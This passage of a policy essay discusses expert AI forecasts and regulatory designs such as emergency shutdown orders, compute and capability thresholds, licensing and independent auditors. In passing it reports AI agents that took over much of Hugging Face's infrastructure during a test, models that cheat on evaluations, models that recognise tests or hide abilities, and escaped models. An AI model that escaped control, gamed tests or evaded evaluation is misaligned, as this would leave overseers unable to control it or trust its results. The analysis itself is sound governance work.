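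## What experts expect, and how well they have forecast

Congress had 36 years of boiler explosions to learn from before it passed the strict steamboat law of 1852. A rule meant to prevent an AI disaster has to rely on expert judgement instead. Experts mostly agree that governments and safety measures are behind, but they have both overestimated and underestimated how fast AI would advance.

### A panel of European policy experts

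Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used a policy Delphi to ask experts about the pacing problem. A policy Delphi is a survey in several rounds, designed to bring out disagreements about policy. In April 2024 they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, EU institutions and companies. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 answered the second, and 29 people answered at least one round. The table gives the first-round answers to four statements.

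| Statement | Unlikely | Neutral | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up in the next ten years | 0% | 18% | 81% |
| Strong global AI governance will exist by the end of the decade | 37% | 36% | 28% |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach will prove future-proof | 24% | 43% | 34% |
| EU regulation will hinder innovation and drive companies elsewhere | 46% | 36% | 19% |

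Most respondents disliked the outcomes they expected. Eighty-six percent called it undesirable for governments to fall behind. The same share wanted global governance, but only 28% thought it likely.

One respondent called the claim that regulation lags behind innovation "an old argument and not universally true". The respondent argued that regulation sets values that new technologies have to meet, and that the EU's data protection law and AI Act can do this because they don't depend on a particular technology. This is a fair point about data protection law, which Italy applied to ChatGPT within four months of its release, but it is less convincing for the AI Act, which lawmakers had to rewrite to cover general-purpose models. Nobody rated the first statement as unlikely, so even this respondent was apparently at least neutral about it.

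In the second round, 84% of respondents said that enough resources for enforcement were important for keeping the AI Act up to date, compared with 61% for a technology-neutral definition of AI and 50% for regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. The EU's later shortage of enforcement staff suggests that the panel was right to emphasize enforcement resources. Most respondents (80%) also rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, but only one of the 19 worked in industry.

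Some of the agreement the study reports is weaker than it sounds, because its measure can count neutral answers toward a consensus. For example, the study reports a "high" consensus on severe safety restrictions for large models by combining neutral answers with those that called the restrictions unlikely, although only 46% thought them unlikely.

### Two international reports

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, covers governance and also whether safety techniques will keep up, which the Delphi did not cover. It finds that technical safeguards are improving but still unreliable. Attacks designed to get around them succeed less often than they used to, but still fairly often. Tests before release have become harder to trust because models more often recognise that they are being tested. According to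 AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the work, said the gap between the pace of AI and the ability to put effective safeguards in place is a critical challenge.

Bengio and colleagues wrote their report to help policymakers with the evidence dilemma, and it also shows how hard the dilemma is. They considered it too early to say whether new laws such as California's SB 53 reduce risk, and their evidence ends in December 2025, two months before publication.

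The UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people can measure or govern them. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to codes of ethics, but found that their effects are rarely measured. It says most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to understand the changes. It also says that without independent testing of the kind used for medicines and aircraft, the public largely depends on developers' goodwill.

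The panel still considers the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It points to tests that have models do real work, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and monitoring after release. All of these cost money, and the panel notes few organisations have invested enough in measurement.

These reports are authoritative but not independent of each other. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, at least two of its other members advised on the earlier report, and the panel cites that report for its account of the evidence dilemma. The UN panel's members say only that they broadly agree with the findings, so readers can't tell how many of them doubt a particular claim.

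Neither report predicts when specific capabilities will arrive. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers can't do this reliably, and they present four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), all of which they consider plausible:

| Progress after 2025 | AI in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human help | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
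| Slows | Is a useful assistant for structured work on a computer | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Continues | Does many professional tasks that take people a month | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years |
| Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The stall already looks less likely than it did in February, because capabilities kept growing in 2026. In May, the longest time horizon METR could measure was 16 hours, about 3.4 doublings short of a working month. Reaching a working month would take 14 months if the horizon doubled every four months, or two years if it doubled every seven. Both dates fall well before 2030, although the OECD has much broader work in mind than METR's tasks.

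### Forecasts that were too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a large group of AI experts since 2025. It also surveys superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts predicted far less progress than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence imply.

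In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the best score any model would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

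The example is a little weaker than it looks. GPT-5.2 was scored on problems from the third quarter of 2025, and models may do worse on later sets. A reader also pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% means it solved five, while a score of 14% would mean about two. Earlier models had together solved three. With so few problems, a score of 33% is consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%.

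However, an earlier study by the institute also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress on three other tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The United Nations panel notes that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad significantly earlier than many experts had predicted.

Forecasters disagree most about whether AI will speed up its own development. METR and the institute surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters for *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). Bengio and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 20% chance that two of the next few years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median superforecaster gave 8%, or 18% if AI first outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

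That question was about a threefold acceleration. METR's October 2026 estimate for Anthropic was about twofold, with an upper end of threefold. The 8% now looks low, but the estimate doesn't settle the question because it covers only one company and uses a later baseline.

### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. It described AI overtaking people at almost everything by about the end of 2027. When the forecasters later compared it with events, they judged that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they have since said "more like 75%". On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, the expected date for "weakly general AI" has also moved later. This is weaker evidence of error than a failed prediction, because it shows only that forecasters changed their minds.

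These mistakes are compatible with the ones about test scores, because models can improve at programming problems faster than experts expect and still take longer than *AI 2027* predicted to transform research and the economy.

The slower pace is also a weak reason for governments to dismiss *AI 2027*, because it would give them only an extra year or so. The scenario covered about 32 months. At 65% to 75% of its pace, the same events would take 43 to 49 months and finish between late 2028 and mid-2029. This assumes that the rest of the scenario is right, including its account of AI automating AI research, and many experts doubt that.

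### Who answers and what they are asked

The Delphi survey's 81% represents 18 people. Even if the panel had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 61% to 93%. But it wasn't random, since only one in seven of the people invited took part. Suppose that 60% of European AI policy experts expect governments to fall behind, and that those who do are three times as likely to answer a survey about it. The survey would then find 82%. The people who declined may have had different views, and we can't rule that out from a small panel with few industry members.

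Question wording can matter even more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites a survey that the institute published in 2023. People who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When the question asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was about one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. An answer that changes this much with wording is no basis for a law. Forecasts of test scores are probably much less sensitive to wording, because the risk of extinction is unusually hard to quantify.

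People can also misread answers to a clear question. The institute asked its panel what share of panelists would eventually choose each of several scenarios for AI progress, and presented the results as probabilities. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that the predicted share of panelists choosing a scenario is not the probability that it will happen. For example, a candidate who steadily polls at 55% of the vote could be almost certain to win, rather than having a 55% chance.

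Definitions also explain some of the disagreement about dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it arrives this century. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms even a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A model could become dangerous long before it met that standard, so legislators would be wrong to read 2050 as the date when serious risks begin.

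Herding is a separate problem. It happens when forecasters move towards what others have said, so their answers agree more without containing more information. If n forecasters' errors have a correlation of r with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of 100 forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as accurate as the average of two independent forecasters. An ordinary Delphi survey encourages some herding because it shows participants the group's answers and asks them to reconsider. Ojanen and colleagues shared only general findings between rounds, and respondents didn't know who else was taking part. This should have limited herding within the survey, though experts who read the same reports can still make the same errors.

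### Dates and measured capabilities

Forecasting errors do the most damage to rules that start on a fixed date. Suppose a government expects a dangerous capability in 24 months and schedules a rule for that month:

| Actual pace compared with forecast | Capability arrives after | Rule starts |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 37 months | 13 months early |
| 75% | 32 months | 8 months early |
| 150% | 16 months | 8 months late |
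| 200% | 12 months | 12 months late |

If a month early and a month late were equally costly, the median forecast would be the right date to choose. Otherwise, the government should choose the date by which the chance that the capability has arrived equals

cost of a month early / (cost of a month early + cost of a month late)

If starting a rule a month late is nine times as bad as starting it a month early, the rule should start when the chance that the capability exists reaches 10%, which could be years before the median date. Legislators therefore need to know how uncertain a forecast is, as well as its median. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so asking a single expert would understate the uncertainty.

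A rule that takes effect when a test detects a capability avoids much of this problem. If progress stalls, the rule never takes effect and imposes little burden. If a model reaches the 2030 forecast almost five years early, as GPT-5.2 did, the rule takes effect early too. But the test has to work, which was far from certain for the best models of 2026.

Such a rule still needs a short-term forecast, because companies and regulators take time to prepare. If they need six months and time horizons double every seven months, the trigger should be at about 55% of the dangerous level. If the doubling time turns out to be four months, they get less than three and a half months' warning. That is about two and a half months too little, but a date set years ahead could be wrong by much more.

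Some rules use computing power as a stand-in for capability. The FRONTIER Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers know how much computing power they use, but they keep finding ways to get the same capability from less. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, although the data are consistent with a factor anywhere from two to six. After two years, a developer could match a model at today's threshold with a ninth of the computing power, or between a quarter and a thirty-sixth given the uncertainty in the estimate. Unless legislators keep lowering the threshold, models as capable as those they meant to cover will fall below it.

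## Fast, adaptive and anticipatory regulation compared

Nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will arrive, so legislators can't avoid the evidence dilemma, in which they must risk acting either too early or too late. Economists have a method for comparing these risks, and the result depends mostly on which mistake is harder to undo.

### The value of waiting

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues for waiting using the concept of a real option from finance, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. For example, a company with a mining lease can watch the price of copper before deciding whether to dig. The right to wait has value, which the company gives up once it starts digging.

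Rinehart thinks regulators hold a similar option. They can use their authority now or wait until they know where the problems are, so the benefits of an early rule have to outweigh the lost flexibility. He argues that in a young industry, waiting is often the best response to a widening gap between technology and law. He adds that AI is still governed in the meantime, because the US government already has more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents, along with powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

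This is a good argument against hurried rules for ordinary products. But an option is valuable only if its holder can use it in time. The bills that would let a federal agency suspend a dangerous model haven't passed, so it isn't clear that any agency has that authority. Rinehart also says that for existential risks, detection is more important than prevention. That works if there is time to act after the warning and before the harm, but OpenAI's agents took over much of Hugging Face's infrastructure in less than 13 hours.

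In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman also see value in waiting, but they would delay widespread use of the technology. In their model, a new technology makes industries more productive but may turn out to be disastrous, and people learn only over time whether it is. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back. Gradual adoption leaves fewer industries stuck and gives people longer to learn. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress can be a reason to adopt it more gradually.

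The two sides mainly disagree about what can't be undone. Rinehart worries about bad rules that stay in force, while Acemoglu and Lensman worry about a dangerous technology that people can't stop using.

### A two-period example

Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous. There are two periods, and by the end of the first, everyone will know whether the technology is dangerous. If it is, it does damage of 30 per period without a rule. A rule prevents all the harm but costs society 10 per period.

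If the government adopts a permanent rule now, it pays 20 whatever happens. If it waits, there is an 80% chance that it pays nothing. There is a 20% chance that it suffers damage of 30 in the first period and then pays 10 for a rule in the second. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

0.2 × (30 + 10) = 8

Waiting has an expected cost of 8, which is much lower than the expected cost of acting now. Never regulating has an expected cost of 12, so the option to regulate later is worth 4.

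Now suppose that a dangerous technology also has a chance q of causing an irreversible disaster in the first period, at a cost of 1,000. The expected cost of waiting becomes

8 + 0.2 × 1,000 × q = 8 + 200q

If q is 1%, waiting costs 10 and is the better choice. If q is 6%, waiting and acting early both cost 20. If q is 10%, waiting costs 28, and the government should act early. Since the technology has only a 20% chance of being dangerous, the break-even point of 6% corresponds to an overall chance of disaster of 1.2%.

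The break-even point also depends on how good the early rule is:

| Early rule | Expected cost of acting now | Acting now wins if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents all harm and is permanent | 20 | 6% |
| Prevents all harm, with repeal if the technology proves safe | 12 | 2% |
| Prevents half the harm in the first period, then works fully, and is permanent | 23 + 100q | 15% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what each side gets right. Permanent or badly aimed rules strengthen the case for waiting, as Rinehart says. But a government can make its rules easier to repeal, and then a much smaller chance of disaster is enough to justify acting early.

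The example also assumes that the truth becomes known on its own after one period. But AI developers hold most of the evidence, so a government that waits may learn little. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains how California's SB 53 is meant to help. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, officials check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write later rules.

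### Emergency orders

Fast regulation shortens the time between a problem and a binding rule, and an emergency order is its quickest form. An official who already has the power can act within days, as Italy's data protection authority did with ChatGPT once it had decided there was a problem. Four American proposals from 2026 would create a similar power over frontier models:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Scope or limit |
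|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Covers development and internal use as well as release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | After certain serious incidents | Excludes incidents during structured testing |
| California's expert report | State officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control | Least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
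| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Only for biological weapons, cyberattacks and escaped models |

The AI Kill Switch Act's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the July break-in, but the bill would probably not have covered that incident. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains, the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others, and the break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, which is very unlikely for a newly released model. By contrast, Crowell & Moring note that the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could restrict a developer's internal use of a model.

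The proposals also differ on whether a court reviews the order before or after it takes effect. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a California order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. State officials would have to lift the order once the danger had passed, and then investigate what went wrong. Anthropic's proposal would require the government to persuade a judge first. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

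Judges can act within a day when they have to, so the extra time may matter less than the extra burden of proof. Courts have often been sceptical of emergency rules. In 2021, a federal appeals court noted that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, had issued ten emergency standards in its fifty-year history. Opponents had challenged six in court, and only one of those had survived. An emergency order against an AI model would be especially vulnerable if it rested on a disputed evaluation of something that hadn't happened yet.

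No order helps until someone notices the problem, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both slow to notice their incidents. California's experts would shorten companies' deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which is sensible but doesn't help with incidents a company hasn't found. The experts would also require developers to show that they can shut down a model. That is probably more useful in a fast attack, because the company can act before any official has read a report.

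### Deadlines and default rules

Congress often tries to speed up an agency by giving it a deadline. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write its rules. But agencies often miss deadlines. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found in 1985 that the Environmental Protection Agency had met only 14% of the deadlines Congress had set for it.

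An agency may meet a deadline by rushing. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) just before its review deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the analysis. If the analysis is right, tight deadlines for AI evaluations could similarly let safety problems through, because testers already struggle to check long transcripts in the time they have.

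In 1984, Congress tried a stronger approach to hazardous waste. It set dates by which the EPA had to decide how companies must treat each group of wastes before burying them. If the EPA missed the final date, the law would automatically ban burying the remaining untreated wastes. These provisions, known as "hammers", meant that companies no longer benefited from delay. A ban would have hurt them more than a treatment standard, so they also wanted the EPA to finish. The EPA issued its last large set of standards on the day of the final deadline in May 1990. The hammer didn't guarantee good rules, however, and a court threw out parts of those standards in 1992.

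According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the American AI Security Act, which Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced in November 2026, would instead let developers release a covered model if the government didn't finish reviewing it in time. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to test whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations.

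This default is useful because it stops an agency from blocking a product indefinitely by doing nothing. But it also means an understaffed agency approves models without checking them, and a developer can gain from a slow review. A better default might allow limited release to a small group of users until the review is finished. The developer would still want a quick answer, and the public would have some protection in the meantime.

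When the standards for its rules on high-risk AI were late, the EU postponed the duties, which removed much of the pressure to finish the standards. Lawmakers could instead have used a "hammer", a simple, strict requirement that would have applied until the standards arrived.

### Planned revision

Adaptive regulation includes a procedure for changing the rules as evidence arrives. The EU's AI Act does this partly through delegated acts, which let the European Commission change certain details without a new law. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list and change the computing threshold above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk. The European Parliament and national governments normally have three months to object, and can extend that by another three.

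That is much faster than the 1,198 days the original Act needed. However, delegated acts can change only the details that lawmakers chose in advance, so they work well for updating outdated numbers but badly for covering categories that nobody thought of. If the 2021 draft had become law with the same powers, the Commission could have added more uses to the list, but it couldn't have written a new set of duties for general-purpose models.

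The code of practice for general-purpose models is also flexible, because experts can update it more easily than lawmakers can amend a statute. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. But signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission still has to judge those companies' compliance in other ways, which takes more of its limited staff time.

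American regulators have rarely planned to revise their rules. *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) surveyed US environmental, health and safety programmes and found few agencies that both revised their rules when new knowledge appeared and took steps to produce that knowledge.

Air pollution law is one of the better examples of adaptive regulation. US law requires the EPA to review its limits for common pollutants every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee, and the government pays for research on the pollutants' effects. But the EPA has often been late, and health groups have had to sue. It first set limits for fine particles in 1997 and tightened them in 2006, 2012 and 2024. That pace may be acceptable for a pollutant whose chemistry doesn't change, but AI models would change greatly in much less time.

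A sunset clause forces legislators to reconsider a rule by making it expire unless they renew it. In the two-period example, this would reduce the downside of acting early. But legislators can let a useful rule expire by accident. The US programme that protected chemical plants from terrorists lapsed in July 2023 because Congress didn't renew it, and inspectors lost their power to enforce it. For a rule against catastrophic AI risks, it would be safer to require a review but keep the rule in force unless legislators repeal it.

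Sandboxes let a regulator learn from supervised trials before it writes general rules. Britain's financial regulator opened an early one in 2016. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that companies raised about 15% more capital after joining it. That is good evidence that the sandbox helped companies, but it is weak evidence about whether customers were safer. Sandboxes are also better suited to a product with a narrow use, such as a loan application, than to a frontier model whose dangers may appear only in unexpected uses.

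### How a computing threshold ages

Anticipatory regulation sets up rules before a harm appears, often with a trigger that brings them into effect. The computing power used to train a model is a popular trigger because the developer knows it in advance and inspectors can check it fairly easily. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient.

The table shows how far the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to keep covering equally capable models. It uses the threefold yearly efficiency gain that Bengio and colleagues cite, as well as the low and high ends of that estimate's range.

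| Years later | Twofold a year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the middle rate, the threshold would have to fall to 10^25 in

log(10) / log(3) = 2.1 years

The EU's AI Act already uses 10^25. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in Congress, uses the same number and would have an official adjust it every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The tenfold difference between the two American bills amounts to only about two years of progress in efficiency.

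Yearly adjustment helps only if the official knows whether to raise or lower the threshold. If a rule is meant to stop models from helping people make biological weapons, its threshold should fall as training gets more efficient, because the danger begins at a certain level of ability. A rule meant to catch unknown risks in the most advanced models needs a threshold that rises as developers train bigger ones, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes. Thresholds based on training computing power also miss improvements made after training, such as letting a model use more computing power when it answers.

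Anthropic's draft avoids some of these problems by also basing coverage on company size. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind it would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. This exempts small companies, but a small company with an efficient method could still build something dangerous.

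### Duties that depend on a test

A trigger based on capability is closer to what regulators care about. A law could, for example, require a developer to add stronger security once tests show that its model has dangerous skills, or to stop using a model internally once tests show that it exceeds its authorised limits. Such duties apply sooner if progress is fast and never apply if the danger doesn't appear.

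But someone has to interpret the test. Suppose stricter rules applied to any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. The rules would have covered the model under two of these methods, but not under METR's standard one, which gave the 11-hour figure. A developer with billions of dollars at stake would argue for the lowest figure, and a court might find that argument hard to reject.

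The law can decide in advance who loses when a test is inconclusive. A capability trigger normally leaves the developer free until a test shows danger, whereas a licence requirement prevents the developer from releasing a model until it has shown that the model is safe enough. The trigger is probably better for small, reversible harms, since it lets people use products that are likely to be fine. For harms that could kill very many people, the two-period example supports requiring a licence.

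Licensing is currently out of favour in Washington. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI security states that its voluntary testing framework doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. S. 2938, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would have officials first test advanced models for abilities such as self-replication and scheming, then recommend standards, certification procedures or licensing requirements based on the results.

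### From transparency to mandatory testing

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the time for this has come. He accepts much of the case for waiting in 2023 and 2024. People could foresee that AI might help make biological weapons or misbehave dangerously, but they didn't know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Early laws could easily have produced useless paperwork while missing the most serious dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which would produce evidence for better rules later.

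He now thinks the risks are clear enough, and his main example is Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit software flaws. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design them badly. His proposal would require outside testing of the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

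The argument fits the theory of option value well. Amodei would also keep stricter measures in reserve for a time when AI is more like weapons-grade nuclear material than like an airliner. But the transparency stage had hardly begun when he published the essay, since SB 53 had been in force for only about five months, and his main evidence came from Anthropic's own work on Mythos. Amodei worries that even the new policies are at least a year behind the technology. This suggests that a plan to gather evidence first and regulate later needs a date or event that triggers regulation, because legislators may otherwise act too late.

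The essay also contains a good objection to its own model of regulation. Amodei complains that new drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process and warns that AI will overload it. A licensing system for AI could develop a similar queue. If a review took six months, time horizons could nearly triple before the developer got an answer. Amodei thinks the two cases differ because he expects AI itself to bring new dangers and AI-designed drugs to be safer than older ones. He may be right, but this doesn't explain how an AI regulator would avoid becoming slow.

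Anthropic's draft bill is also weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft itself, while the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to halt a model. Amodei wants protection against political favouritism, and a judge's approval would provide some. But the department would usually have to show that a disaster was foreseeable and near, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design is safe before anyone flies in it.

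### Private inspectors

Governments that can't keep up with the technology can pay or require others to do some of the checking. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose licensing private regulators. The government would set required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators would compete to develop better and cheaper methods. The government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

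Private regulators are attractive because they could replace an outdated test in weeks, without a change in the law. The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator, as steamboat captains could choose the most lenient inspector after 1838.

California has started to build a system of this kind. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for certifying independent verification organisations. According to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), these organisations must have enough technical expertise to review models for safety risks and recommend ways to address them. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry for auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law and sets standards for the auditors' independence and integrity.

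These laws help create a supply of qualified checkers, and the next step would be to make companies use them. In November, an expert group that included Hadfield advised on a state report that recommends mandatory, continuing oversight of large developers. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state would set the baseline standards and independent testing would cover training and development as well as release. UA.News adds that the checkers would turn the standards into test procedures and give state regulators their unredacted findings. That would be a large improvement on the access METR has had, since OpenAI and Anthropic could both withhold material from publication.

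Auditors' independence is harder to guarantee. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The article therefore suggests that state officials might assign auditors to companies.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence for that idea. Factories there used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors reported 7% of factories as breaking the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80%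 less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment may be too optimistic a guide to AI auditing, because a judgement about whether a model is hiding its abilities is harder for a second inspector to check than a chimney measurement. But random assignment would at least remove an auditor's reason to please the client, and it would cost the state little.

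### Voluntary commitments

Soft law is the quickest kind of rule to write because it doesn't have to be passed into law. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant collected 634 soft law programmes for AI from 2001 to 2019, including principles, standards and voluntary codes. Only about three in ten publicly mentioned any way to enforce or implement them. This suggests that writing principles is much easier than getting people to follow them, though the other programmes may still have had some effect.

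The White House accord of September 2026 is a stronger example than most, since the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia all signed it with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, but leaves open later regulation. It came about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, far sooner than Congress is likely to pass a law. If the accord brings more auditors into the companies, it could also help develop the methods a later law would need.

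Its weakness is that any of the companies can stop cooperating when the commitments become expensive. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that when transparency is voluntary, outsiders see only what companies allow. They asked for mandatory, independent audits and government-set standards. The record of outside access to OpenAI and Anthropic supports their position.

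A law can also turn a voluntary commitment into a binding one. The California State Assembly describes SB 53 as requiring a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The company still decides what to promise, and it can change the framework later if it publishes its reasons. The law makes these promises more reliable but doesn't require them to be stronger. It also puts a cautious company at a slight disadvantage, since it can be penalized for breaking a promise that a careless rival never made.

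### The timetable for new rules

Several members of Congress want to go beyond voluntary commitments. On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill that would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and give the government targeted emergency powers. The bill would also let states adopt stricter rules, whereas Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on audits and incident reporting.

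The sponsors say the bill can adapt as the technology changes, but they were still asking experts for advice on its text. Whether it can adapt will depend on the details. It could stay useful for years if it lets an agency update test requirements, but it would soon need amending if it lists today's tests in the statute.

California may be able to regulate faster than Congress. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, points out that Congress would have to overcome a presidential veto, while California's governor and legislature broadly agree. But the state's recommendations aren't law, and the legislature doesn't return until 7 December. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, about 390 days after the legislature returns. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow about ninefold in that time.

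A California law can take effect more quickly, as soon as the governor signs it, if two-thirds of each house vote to treat it as urgent. Wiblin notes that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. He considers a court challenge the bigger risk. A narrow urgent law on shutdown plans and incident reporting might be easier to defend than one that covers everything in the report, and legislators could pass the rest through the usual process.

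### Requiring methods that don't exist yet

Fast regulation raises Rinehart's worry about premature rules again. OpenAI has published a blueprint for federal regulation, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on evaluation methods that nobody has developed yet. The paper argues that although the blueprint reads like a list of duties, some of them must come before others. If a law required an audit before anyone knew how to do one properly, companies might pass a meaningless test and the public might feel safer than it should.

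This is a strong objection to some rules, such as requiring proof that a frontier model isn't deceiving its testers, but a weak one to rules about methods that already exist. OpenAI and Anthropic both had monitors or filters that they failed to use everywhere. A law requiring them to use these tools everywhere, keep records and report failures wouldn't have needed new science.

Legislators could require existing safety methods now, fund research on the missing ones, and give an agency the power to require those once they work. Without that power, Congress would have to pass a new law to require each new method.

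### Companies that help write the rules

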